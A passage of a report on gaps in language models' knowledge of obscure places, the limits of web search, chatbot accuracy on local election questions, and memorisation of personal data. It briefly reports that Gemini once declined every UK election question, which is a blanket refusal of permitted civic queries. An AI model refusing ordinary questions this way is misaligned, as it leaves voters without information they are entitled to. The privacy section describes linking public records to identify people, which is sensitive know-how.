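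The language of the documents and the language of the question both matter, but the second is easier to test. Mosolova and Seddah asked 3,300 of their questions in six European languages, and average accuracy ranged from 51% in English and French to 45% in Dutch. In *TiEBe*, scores were similar in most languages but much lower in Amharic and in Tok Pisin, which is spoken in Papua New Guinea. The language of the question therefore seems to lower accuracy by a few points for widely written languages and by many more for others.

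The models did better in English than in Arabic, even on facts from Arabic Wikipedia. But when Llama 3.1 didn't have the answer to one of these questions, it said so 51.5% of the time in Arabic and only 5% of the time in English. Asking it in English would therefore produce slightly more right answers but far more invented ones.

English text alone can't explain why models know so much about the United States. LLaMmlein, a model trained only on German, scored 44% on the French quiz's questions about North America and 38% on those about Europe. Neither score is far above guessing, and the North American questions may have been easier. Still, Mosolova and Seddah reasonably take the gap as a sign that American subjects are prominent in other languages too.

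Poor official statistics can explain only some of the results. Where a government rarely counts its people, there are fewer published figures to learn, and the World Bank's number may be uncertain. A model that learned a different estimate is then marked wrong. This probably widened the gap in Moayeri and colleagues' test, but it can't explain the results for lists of award-winning films.

The amount of text is the best single explanation, though not a sufficient one, as Chile shows. Income is one of the main causes of how much text there is. Kawasaki tried to separate the amount of text from distance to Spain's vocabulary and found that text mattered more in the yes-or-no version and distance more in the list version. That result is tentative because it covers only 21 countries and uses web text in place of the models' real training data. None of these studies changed the amount of text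 about a country and retrained a model, which would be the only way to be sure.

### Cities, counties and villages

Whether the gap also runs through rich countries matters more for the argument about power, and there the evidence is thin.

The most detailed test, *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), contains 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. About 6,100 came from the census and similar official sources, and the rest came from local news and Reddit forums for towns and cities. A typical census question asks for a county's median household income or compares its unemployment rate with another county's. The news and Reddit questions cover local events, customs and government.

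None of the 13 models, the newest from 2025, got more than 56.8% of the questions from news and forums right, and none reached 15.5% on numerical questions. The numerical scores may sound worse than they are, since few residents could give their county's median income either. But both a planner who needed that number and the model would have to look it up.

Even this test leaves out the worst-documented counties. For the official figures, Gao and colleagues could use only the 681 counties, out of roughly 3,000 in the country, that had complete data on their 34 measures. They drew 60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural counties from those. The news questions came from 313 local outlets, so there were none about counties that those outlets didn't cover.

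The headline scores also combine urban and rural counties, so they don't show how far rural areas lag behind. In a study cited by Kerche and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT about environmental justice in every US county and got less detailed answers for rural and poorer ones. Those answers weren't necessarily less accurate, and there may have been less to report about those counties.

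Outside the United States, researchers have studied cities far more often than villages. The audit of GPT-4o mini included British cities only if they had more than 100,000 people. A question bank drawn from Wikipedia can't cover a village that has no article. Models very likely know less about villages than about cities, because recall depends on how often a fact appears in the training data, but nobody can yet measure the difference reliably.

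Still, the county results show that models can know little about a place even when it is in a rich, English-speaking country. The United States belongs to the region where models made the smallest errors on national statistics, but they missed more than five in six numerical questions about its counties. The two tests measure errors differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if the data centre company moved its project from Chad to Ohio, its AI system would probably know much more about the country's laws and economy, and only a little more about the commissioners.

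## Whether search closes the gap

If the data centre company's AI system doesn't know who sits on an Ohio county's commission, it can look the names up. Search would close the gap if it worked equally well for obscure and famous subjects. But it may work best for the subjects people have written the most about. In that case, search could improve every answer and still leave models much less reliable on Chad than on Ohio.

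### From the question to the right clerk

Suppose an agent needs a county clerk's name and has detected that it can't recall the name. Five things must then go right for the agent to get it through search.

A search agent can find a county clerk's name only if someone has published it on a page the agent can open. If nobody has, a good agent would report that it found nothing, but a worse one might name the clerk of a neighbouring county, whose page looks almost the same.

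The page must also be in the search engine's index, the catalogue of pages it searches. If it isn't, the agent can't tell whether the page exists.

The agent then has to write a query that retrieves the page. A search for a county with a common name may return a county of the same name in another state, or an old directory that lists the previous clerk. *K-BrowseComp* describes a run in which a Korean model found the right list of cartoon emoticons, but then misspelled the characters' names in its next queries and never confirmed who had created the one it needed.

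Next, the agent has to read the page correctly. Many counties list their staff in tables, and an agent can take a name from the wrong row or mistake the deputy clerk for the clerk.

Finally, the model has to match what it read to the right person and office. A page about a Jim Miller who once served as clerk may refer to a different county, or a different Jim Miller.

If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five work 59% of the time. At 98% per step, all five work 90% of the time. An agent can also try again, which helps only if the page exists and the agent can tell when an attempt has failed. If one attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time.

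### Early tests with Wikipedia

The best-known early test of search on obscure subjects is PopQA, introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022). It has about 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as who directed a film, drawn from Wikidata, and it ranks their subjects by Wikipedia page views. Without search, the best version of GPT-3 correctly answered 35% of all the questions, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects.

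The researchers then used software to fetch one Wikipedia paragraph and place it before each question. On the 4,000 most obscure questions, a model with 2.7 billion parameters that was given these paragraphs beat the far larger GPT-3 without them. On popular subjects, though, retrieval could make large models less accurate, because a misleading paragraph sometimes led them to get a question wrong that they had answered correctly without it. A system that searched only when the subject was obscure avoided much of this problem. It raised accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of running GPT-3.

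*CRAG* (2024) found the same pattern with GPT-4 Turbo. Without retrieval, the model scored 21% for truthfulness on the most popular subjects and 8% on the most obscure. Simple retrieval narrowed that gap from 13 points to 3, but only 6 points of the narrowing came from better scores on obscure subjects. The other 4 came from worse scores on popular ones.

Both results are now mainly of historical interest. Current agents read many pages and can discard a misleading one, so search probably does much less harm to answers about popular subjects. PopQA also makes it easy to find a relevant page. Its subjects come from Wikidata and most have at least some coverage in Wikipedia, while a county clerk usually has no entry in either.

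### Names that belong to several people

Some PopQA questions are also ambiguous, which made search look less useful than it is. A question about "John Miller's occupation" has no single answer if several John Millers are on record. *LongTailQA* (Xion, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) found that 8–30% of the long-tail questions in PopQA and two similar tests use a name shared by more than one entity. Rewriting the questions to specify the entity raised accuracy by up to 24.7%.

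Models with retrieval gained much more than models without it from being told exactly whom a question was about. This is probably because an ambiguous name can send a search to the wrong document, whereas clarifying the name does little for a model that never stored the fact. Models did very well when they received only the right documents, but fetching more documents didn't raise accuracy, presumably because extra documents about other people with the same name gave the models more chances to go wrong.

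The company's system could usually name the county in its query, but that wouldn't make the county's own records clearer. Minutes may refer only to "Commissioner Miller", and some counties publish them as scanned images. *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025) tested how well software matches names in old documents to the right people and things. One of the best specialised tools matched only about 15% of the little-known ones. Language models did better, but spelling errors from scanning caused many of them to make mistakes, even where human readers could easily tell who was meant.

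### Does search help the Global South catch up?

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* directly tested whether search narrows the gap between regions. The researchers collected 600 news claims, half of them true, with 100 from each of six regions. They asked three models from 2024 to label each claim true, false or unclear. Each model labeled the claims under three conditions: alone, as an agent that could look up Wikipedia pages, and with the news article or fact-check that settled the claim. The table gives accuracy for the Global North, then for the Global South.

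| Model | Alone | Searching Wikipedia | Given the right article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% / 55.3% | 42.3% / 23.3% | 99.7% / 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% / 77.7% | 63.0% / 34.0% | 99.0% / 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% / 75.3% | 88.3% / 72.0% | 99.7% / 98.3% |

When the three models could search Wikipedia, their average gap grew from about 16 points to 21, mostly because Claude's doubled. The gap almost disappeared when the models had the right article.

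The drop in accuracy comes mostly from abstention. GPT-4o answered "unclear" to 184 claims when it worked alone and to 396 when it could search, and the researchers counted every "unclear" as an error. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 94% of the time alone and 97% with Wikipedia. Claude was right 92% of the time in both cases. Access to Wikipedia made these two models answer "unclear" far more often, but it did not make their definite answers less accurate.

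An encyclopedia is also a poor place to check recent rumours. One claim concerned a supposed remark by Vladimir Putin about "rich Africans". GPT-4o tried to open the "Controversies" section of Putin's Wikipedia page, which didn't exist, then retrieved a general passage about his public image and answered "false". The answer was correct, but the passage could hardly have settled the question. An agent that could search news sites in each region might have done much better.

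The near-perfect scores in the last column also need some caution, because the article supplied for each false claim was a published fact-check that more or less gave the answer, and with every score near 100% there was little room for a regional gap. The scores do show that these models had no special difficulty *understanding* news from Africa or Latin America once they had it.

### 300 Korean questions

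*K-BrowseComp*, from June 2026, is a much harder test for agents. Its 17 question writers had to make each question depend on at least four steps or four separate conditions. In one example, the agent must identify the poem in question 29 of a 2018 practice exam, find the poet's tenth collection, and give the title of its thirteenth poem. Native speakers checked all 300 questions in the main set.

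GPT-5.5 answered 45.67% of them. GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.1 each reached 30.67%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30%. No model from a Korean developer scored above 10.33%, and one sent the search tool so many malformed requests that it couldn't complete the test. A model made for Korean users may well be better at Korean language and culture, but the test also required planning a search and keeping track of the results.

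On BrowseComp, an English test from 2025 with the same kind of question, GPT-5.5's reported score is 84.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is 83.4%.

The researchers sorted the models' failures into nine types, which the table groups by the stage of the search.

| Stage | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Planning | The first searches led nowhere useful |
| Reaching the page | The evidence lay behind a page structure the agent couldn't get through |
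| Reading | The agent misread a table, list, ranking or database |
| Matching | It chose the wrong source or candidate, or couldn't resolve a rare name, alias or old spelling |
| Combining | It lost the link between sources, dropped a condition, or made a mistake in counting or dates |
| Answering | It never finished, or gave no valid answer |

Many failures came after an agent had found relevant pages. In one case, the task was to name a pop group that met several conditions, including the members' nationality and which albums the group had released. The model searched for each clue separately, matched the clues to different groups and answered "Winner", which didn't meet the album condition. The right answer was Ladies' Code. The model lost track of which group met which conditions, and this could happen just as easily with well-documented groups.

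### What the 39-point drop can show

The two tests differ in how much searching the agents could do, which search tool they used and how hard the questions were, as well as in language. Searching in a less documented language may therefore explain only part of GPT-5.5's 39-point drop.

Each agent in the Korean test could make up to ten searches per question. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.1 searches when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong, so it often came close to the limit. The researchers raised the limit to 20 on a sample of 100 questions, but only for two weaker models. One model's score went from 29% to 28% and the other's from 12% to 16%, changes small enough to be due to chance. The test doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would have done better with more searches.

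All the agents also used the same search service, Perplexity. When the researchers switched to Exa, the score of Google's Gemma 4 fell from 29% to 17%, while that of LG's K-EXAONE rose from 12% to 15%. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) also found that changing the search tool helped one model and hurt another, this time with stronger models. Replacing the developers' own search tools with Exa raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 19% to 27% and lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 32% to 22%, which put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead.

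Changing the test set-up can lower a score a lot even when everything stays in English. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro English questions in the style of BrowseComp and a fixed collection of documents to search. It scored 65% with a good search system and 45% with simple keyword matching, about 18 and 38 points below the 83.4% reported for BrowseComp itself. DeepSeek's score dropped by 53 points on the Korean questions, so something besides the set-up probably contributed. For GPT-5.5, the set-up alone could plausibly explain most of the drop.

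Having only one run matters less, because with 300 questions chance could move a score of 46% by about six points either way, far too little to explain a 39-point difference.

Nobody has matched the difficulty of the two sets. The Korean questions are hard. Native speakers with a search engine and 30 minutes solved 1 of a sample of 30, while GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the same 30. That comparison matters at least as much to the argument about power as the drop from BrowseComp, because an AI that finds obscure Korean facts half the time has an advantage over rivals who almost never find them in half an hour.

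Comparing topics within the Korean test at least keeps the language and search tool the same. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 51% of the entertainment questions, but only five of the 20 on science, IT and academia, many of which involved people and institutions with few pages about them. This is consistent with search being harder when fewer pages exist, but 20 questions is a very small sample, and they may also have required more difficult reasoning.

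The study also produced some incidental evidence, however, that search can help. The researchers had an AI agent write extra questions from Korean web pages and reject any that were too easy. It rejected 168 of 268 candidates, in most cases because an ordinary search brought up the answer directly. Many fairly obscure facts seem easy to find if they are on an indexed page and the question asks for them directly.

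### Other browsing tests from 2026

Other tests from 2026 cover other languages, and some include newer models, but none includes Claude Fable 5.2. Their results suggest that the kind of question matters more than how much online text exists in the language.

The questions in *HyperBrowseComp* are probably the hardest. Native or highly proficient speakers wrote 423 of them in 13 languages, and about 64% require something other than text, such as a video, a map or a scanned book. One German question starts from a video of a truck-driving game. The agent has to identify the real street shown and the bank on it, then use the bank's pay report for 2010 to name the division with the second-highest operating profit. Five models were tested with their developers' search tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, answering 32% of the questions correctly, and all five failed on the same 244 questions.

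The models failed most often on German and Indonesian questions. Vietnamese was the easiest language for them, although it has much less text online than German. Aji and colleagues warn that the questions may be harder in some languages than in others. Native speakers tried ten questions in each of Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, typically spending about an hour per question. They got 15 of the 30 right, and Gemini got 13. Both got the right answer on only eight questions, so a person and an AI working together could have found more answers than either did alone.

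*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that need evidence in at least two languages. The clues that make a question multilingual have no English or Chinese name in Wikidata. To reach the town of Čelinac, for example, an agent has to identify a church named in Wikidata only in French and an abbot named there only in Serbian. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 69.7%, the best of ten models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last with 33.8%. Agents could take up to 1,000 steps and six hours on each question, far more than ten searches allow.

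About 66% of the errors the researchers could classify came before the agent had searched or read pages in all the languages it needed. In 38% of errors, the agent covered only some of the right languages, and in 22% it moved to an unhelpful one. It stayed in the language of the question or got stuck in English in only 6%. In about 2% of errors, the answer had already appeared in a page or a list of results and the agent failed to use it.

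Search doesn't fully replace stored knowledge, because these agents need some general knowledge of a region to search well for details about it. For example, an agent that can't guess that a Bosnian town has ties to a French one has no reason to search in French.

For well-documented subjects, the language of the question may hardly matter. Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *MARCA*, asked 14 models the same 52 questions in English and Portuguese, three times each, and graded the answers against checklists. Gemini 3 Pro satisfied 88.5% of the checklist items in English and 89.6% in Portuguese, and GPT-5.2 satisfied 83.7% and 85.5%. Some other models did worse in Portuguese, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 59% compared with 66% in English.

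But the questions are translations, and an agent can look up some of the answers, such as the winners of the Golden Globes, in English whatever language the user writes in. Almeida and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when only Portuguese pages have the answer, as with some Brazilian government posts. Questions about a county office in Brazil's interior would test search much better than questions about the Golden Globes.

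### Finding a page and understanding it

The study by Lu and colleagues comes closest to showing which step fails. They kept 830 questions in English and had GPT-5.4 translate the documents that answer them, so that each question's evidence was in one of 12 languages, including English. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 65% to 42%.

For three other models, the researchers also skipped the search and supplied every relevant document. Qwen3.6, a smaller open-weight model, shows the pattern clearly:

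| | Had to search | Received the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in English | 39% | 94% |
| Evidence in various languages | 18% | 89% |

Translation lowered the model's score by 21 points when it had to search for the documents, but by only 5 when it was given them. The model had far more difficulty finding the evidence than using it, including in English.

The same holds for languages with little text online. When the evidence was in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba or Zulu, Qwen3.6 answered 11% of the questions by searching, compared with 18% for seven more widely written languages. When given the documents, it answered 87% and 90%. The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain the differences in search results, since Qwen3.6 answered only 4% of the questions with Japanese evidence, compared with 17% for Swahili. These two figures are rough, however, because there were 69 questions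 per language.

More searching didn't make up the difference in scores between the translated and English evidence. A small OpenAI model at its highest effort made about 29 searches per question and scored 15% on the translated evidence, the same as it scored on the English evidence at its lowest effort, with two searches. The average gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stated confidence and its actual accuracy also rose from 12 points to 19, which makes the model less likely to try again when it should.

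The experiment may exaggerate the language problem, because the translations also changed proper names, so an English search for a name could miss the page. In another way it understates the problem, because the researchers made Wolof documents for every question assigned to Wolof, and the real web may have none.

Search is a smaller obstacle where companies have to publish detailed accounts. In *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), nine models filled in tables of figures about firms and markets. Failures to find information made up only 12–14% of the errors, while more than 70% came from calculations or from handling missing and conflicting figures. The benchmark's design partly explains this, since only one figure in eight could be copied straight from a document. Still, a task about large companies mostly tests what an agent does with information that is easy to find. Looking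 up a county clerk mostly tests search, because a single name needs no calculation once the agent has the right page.

### How to separate rarity from difficulty

Most browsing tests ask about rare facts through difficult puzzles, so a low score could come from the rarity of the fact or the difficulty of the puzzle. An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the question and the fact the same and changing only the number of pages that state the fact.

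As in the recall test proposed earlier, researchers could invent 400 counties, each with one clerk. They would add pages about these counties to a large collection of ordinary web pages with its own search engine. The collection would be fixed, as it was in Lu and colleagues' work. In one version, 100 clerks would appear on a single page, 100 on three pages, 100 on ten and 100 on thirty. Three more versions would rotate the groups so that every clerk appeared once at each level. A hard-to-spell name or a confusing county website would then affect all four levels equally.

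Each agent would get two kinds of question about who a county's clerk is. One would name the county, and the other would give four clues that the agent had to combine to identify it, as in *K-BrowseComp*. In a separate condition, the agent would receive the right page without searching. The software would record whether the page appeared in the results, whether the agent opened it, and what the agent answered, which would show the step at which each failure happened.

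With 400 questions at each level, chance would move a score by about five points at most. It would affect comparisons between levels less, because the clerks are the same at each level. Running the test several times, with two search engines and with limits of 10 and 100 searches, would show how much the results depend on the set-up.

To test the effect of namesakes, half the clerks on the same pages could then share a name with someone better known. Translated copies of the county websites would show whether an agent does worse in Amharic than in English. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) already compares agents this way on six websites in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic, though it tests how well they use websites.

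If agents answered the simple question almost as well when one page named the clerk as when thirty did, but failed the four-clue version however many pages there were, low browsing scores would mostly reflect how hard the puzzles are. Search would then close most of the gap for any clerk whose name is on an indexed page. If accuracy on the simple question fell from, say, 95% with thirty pages to 50% with one, the obstacle would be rarity, and an agent would often fail to find the clerk of a small county even when the county had published the name.

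## How chatbots do on local government and elections

Nobody has run that experiment, but several groups have asked chatbots how, where and for whom people in a particular place can vote. These tests are the closest available measure of how well AI systems know local institutions. The correct answers differ between counties or constituencies and often change between elections, and researchers can grade chatbots' responses against official sources. The United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, according to Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026), and voters can struggle to find the right website.

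Most of the chatbots could search the web, so the tests measure whole products, not just stored knowledge. Elections are also a favourable subject because, as de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni point out in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), officials, civic groups and journalists publish far more about them than about less visible parts of government. A chatbot that gives the correct registration deadline for a county may be unable to answer any questions about its planning commission.

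### Error rates from 0% to 34%

De la Fuente and colleagues tested chatbots on US voting rules for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, which published the results in September. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers similar questions. *Electoral Hallucinations*, by the British think tank Demos, reports a test before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) summarises a study of close US races for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). In The Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), Schaul and Duncan requested guides for addresses in every US county.

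| Test | Date | Products | Questions | False or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demos | 27 March 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok, Replika | 75 per product, on three Scottish constituencies | 34.1% |
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Registration and election dates in six states (497 answers) | ChatGPT 8.2%, Google 6.9% |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Also polling places, postal voting and candidates, in three states (402 answers) | 0% |
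| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark | 15 voting questions for each of ten states | English 12%, Spanish 18% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, two Google search products | Voting logistics, from a study of 63 races | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Published October 2026 | Six, including ChatGPT, Claude and Alexa+ | Voter guides for addresses in every county (over 3,000 guides) | Wrong congressional district in 22% of guides that named one |

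The rates differ partly because the tests differ. Robinson's *The New Election Threat* adds that 55.6% of the answers in the Scottish test were entirely accurate. Reliability varied significantly between the five services, according to Local Government Lawyer. The average gives Replika, a companion app, the same weight as ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to how accurate the best service is.

The 0% error rate in States United's second round is less impressive than it looks. Partway through the round, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no claim that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 answers were lists of this kind. The graders also counted true but incomplete answers as accurate, and the questions and states changed between rounds, so the fall from 7–8% doesn't reliably measure progress.

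De la Fuente and colleagues set a harder test: they chose states partly because election rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, and they failed any answer that left out something a voter needed. Of the English answers, 29% failed, more than half of them because they were incomplete. GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time and Gemini 84%, compared with 61–66% for the other four models. The researchers asked each question only once per language, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

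### Claude's one in three

In IFPG's October sample, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If all seven products answered about the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged around 7% wrong or outdated answers. 5.9% of the answers contained errors that could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

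McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported these results for NPR, the US public broadcaster, and asked the companies to respond. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes their replies. Anthropic's spokesperson said that part of the research used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had checked the developer version against the web version and found their answers comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI said that a different experiment, in which NPR itself had pressed chatbots to recommend candidates, did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

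Claude also did badly in Schaul and Duncan's results. It and Alexa+ each named the wrong congressional district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest errors, but mainly because they usually named no district. Across all six products, 48% of the guides left the district out, about 41% gave the right one and 11% gave a wrong one. Precision was 78%, much higher than the 41% accuracy, because it counts only the guides that named a district.

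Chatbots used to decline questions far more openly. Google's Gemini declined every question in a test before the 2024 UK election, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*. By September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were becoming more open to questions about the midterms, according to *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026). Answering more questions will help more voters, but it also creates more chances to mislead them.

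### Old rules, wrong places and missing names

Outdated information produced some of the most consistent errors. If the signature on a postal ballot doesn't match the one on file, Arizona gives the voter time after the election to fix it. The limit used to be five business days, but a temporary law made it five calendar days for 2026. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test, every model except Gemini gave the old limit at least once. For Pennsylvania, all six models also gave the answer at least once that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could by itself get a ballot rejected, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

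Comparing models on the same questions helps distinguish missing information from poor searching. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of its answers fully right, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%. Much of the information must have been available, because one model usually gave the right answer.

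Government websites don't necessarily solve the problem, since an official page can be years out of date. GPT-5.5 took 95% of its citations from government sources and Gemini took only 38%, yet they were the two most accurate models. Whether a model searches at all seems to matter more than how often it cites government sources. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, probably because the model hadn't searched.

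Chatbots also get **places and offices** wrong. Summer's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* describes a BBC test of six chatbots before the 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Copilot put a town in the wrong constituency. Gemini's list of likely candidates for one constituency included a member who had died in 2025 and someone who was standing in another constituency.

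Claude named Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the US Senate in Wyoming. Both were on the ballot, but Meier was running for re-election as state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. Claude could easily make the same mistake with a county clerk, whom few pages mention.

Some of these errors come from websites. When Schaul and Duncan asked for a guide to an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated the wrong congressional district from a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected the error. Few other pages may directly state the district for an address in a small county, so a chatbot has little to check such a page against.

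**Invented people and events** are rarer in these reports but potentially more damaging. In the Scottish test, chatbots invented a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Asking again may not expose an invention, because the chatbot can repeat it. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, collected almost 600,000 answers around the time of three German state elections in 2024 and found that false scandals and wrong dates often recurred.

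**Incomplete answers** were the most common failure in the ISD study and the main one in answers to States United's questions about candidates. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, compared with 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state, the official who oversees elections in many states. The length of the candidate list probably explains this pattern. The obscurity of the office can't, because governors are much better known than secretaries of state. Arizona had at least nine candidates for governor, with more still able to file. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of including each candidate, independently of the others, it will name every candidate 73% of the time in a three-person race but only 39% of the time in a nine-person race.

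Chatbots also leave out facts that they can supply when asked. Utah requires voters to write four digits of an identification number on a postal ballot, but officials can still count a ballot that lacks them by checking the signature instead. Models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers when asked directly about the digits, but in only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting. Incomplete answers are less of an obstacle than false ones to an AI that needs local information, because it could ask follow-up questions, though it would need a reason to ask about the digits.

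### Do smaller places get worse answers?

If rarity is the main problem, error rates should rise as jurisdictions get smaller. None of these tests was designed to measure that. Most of the ISD questions concern rules that apply to a whole state. Only two are about where to vote in a named county: Pamlico, a small county on the North Carolina coast, and Harris, the Texas county that includes Houston. The ISD report gives no separate results for those two questions.

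In the ISD test, 7% of the answers about Georgia were outdated or wrong, compared with 28% for Ohio. Both are large, well-documented states, so the difference doesn't show whether chatbots do worse on places with less documentation. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the low scores in Ohio, Arizona and North Carolina to complicated rules and recent changes. A small county with simple, stable rules might therefore get better answers than a large one whose rules have just changed.

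The BBC test hints that local details are harder. All six chatbots correctly explained the new voting system that applied across Wales, but their lists of local candidates contained every kind of mistake. *CIVI*, described earlier, also found better results on federal questions than on local ones. But these comparisons mix the size of the place with the kind of question, since one rule is easier to report than a long list of names. Chatbots can also find local candidates. In 2024, ChatGPT and Perplexity both gave the Reuters Institute the right ones for Alyn and Deeside, a constituency in north-east Wales.

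Chatbots have similar difficulties in less-covered languages. In the ISD test, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones, and most of the difference came from omissions. IFPG found that 32% of Spanish voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Since the US rules are the same in both languages, the gap must come from how the products search and answer, or from how much has been published in Spanish.

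AfricTivistes' *AI Continues to Disinform Users on Electoral Questions* covers the least-documented setting, Senegal's 2024 legislative elections. It tested five chatbots with fourteen questions in both French and Wolof. The chatbots answered 21% of the questions fully correctly and didn't attempt 29%. Answers were partly or wholly wrong 47% of the time in Wolof and 41% in French, a difference of only four answers out of 70 in each language. The overall results are much worse than those from the United States in 2026, but the products were two years older and the study had no matching questions about a well-documented country.

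Schaul and Duncan's guides come closest to providing the data for a proper comparison, because they cover every US county. Sorting the counties by population would be a useful start, but congressional districts are a poor measure of local knowledge because they could easily make the smallest places look like the best known. Wyoming has only one district, so any chatbot that knows this gets the whole state right. A big urban county may contain parts of several districts, so a chatbot has to work out which one an address is in.

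No published study appears to have asked chatbots for the same local officials across a large sample of counties. For a better test, researchers could adapt the earlier proposal on county clerks by drawing counties at random from several population bands and asking the same products to name each county's clerk, sheriff and commission chair. They would also need to record how many web pages name each official and how recently the office changed hands. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a high error rate in small counties reflected sparse documentation or recent turnover.

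If the error rate rose from 14% in big counties to 20% in small ones, a study would need about 600 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those answers should come from many counties, because one bad website could make every answer about a county wrong.

### Quick answers and longer investigations

All these tests used consumer products that answered a short question in one reply or after a few prompts. The ISD researchers chose models that people could use without a subscription, so they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Anthropic's strongest model. The average answer cost between 1.7 and 17.5 cents, depending on the model, and the more expensive models usually gave more complete answers. An agent with a $3 budget for one county could spend at least 17 times as much. It could check the date of every page, compare the county's site with the state's, and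 enter the address into the official polling place finder.

Better data would also help. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects official voting information, would supply ChatGPT with polling places and other details from the autumn. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Schaul and Duncan still found serious errors, but a complete and current feed could eventually remove many mistakes about deadlines and polling places. So today's error rates are weak evidence of what a determined AI could find out about election rules.

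Sometimes a user can supply the missing information. Before a local school board election, Cornell professor David Rand gave an AI system an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidate was the best match, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The system needed no prior information about the candidates, but somebody had to have filmed them, and the video contained only what they chose to say in public.

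These tests leave out much of what the data centre company wants to know. A county election board may publish its deadlines, its members' names and its meeting minutes. A chatbot could learn all of that without learning whether the chair or a long-serving staff member really decides where the polling places go.

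## What models know and can infer about people who are not famous

An AI system could make a claim about someone like the chair of a county election board in four ways. It could reproduce text from its training data. It could guess from the name; for example, a woman called Agnieszka Kowalska very likely speaks Polish. It could draw inferences from what the person has written or posted. Or it could link scattered public records, such as a list of graduates, a race result and a letter to a newspaper, until only one person fits.

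The answer alone rarely shows how the model arrived at it. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that a correct answer may come from a memorised record, clues in the context, combined details or what is true of most people. The difference matters to anyone who has to deal with the person, because a guess based only on the name Agnieszka Kowalska is the same for everyone who has it and contains nothing specific to the one who chairs the board.

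### Remembered phone numbers and coauthors

Memory is easiest to measure with details that are hard to guess. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of older open models whose training text is public. The researchers found 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on a network) in that text, then gave the models the words that came just before each one. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of these details exactly, including about 20% of the email addresses but only 4% of the phone numbers.

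Many email addresses combine a person's name with an employer's web address, so guessing may explain part of that gap. Phone numbers have no such pattern after the area code, and the models completed area codes about five times as often as whole numbers.

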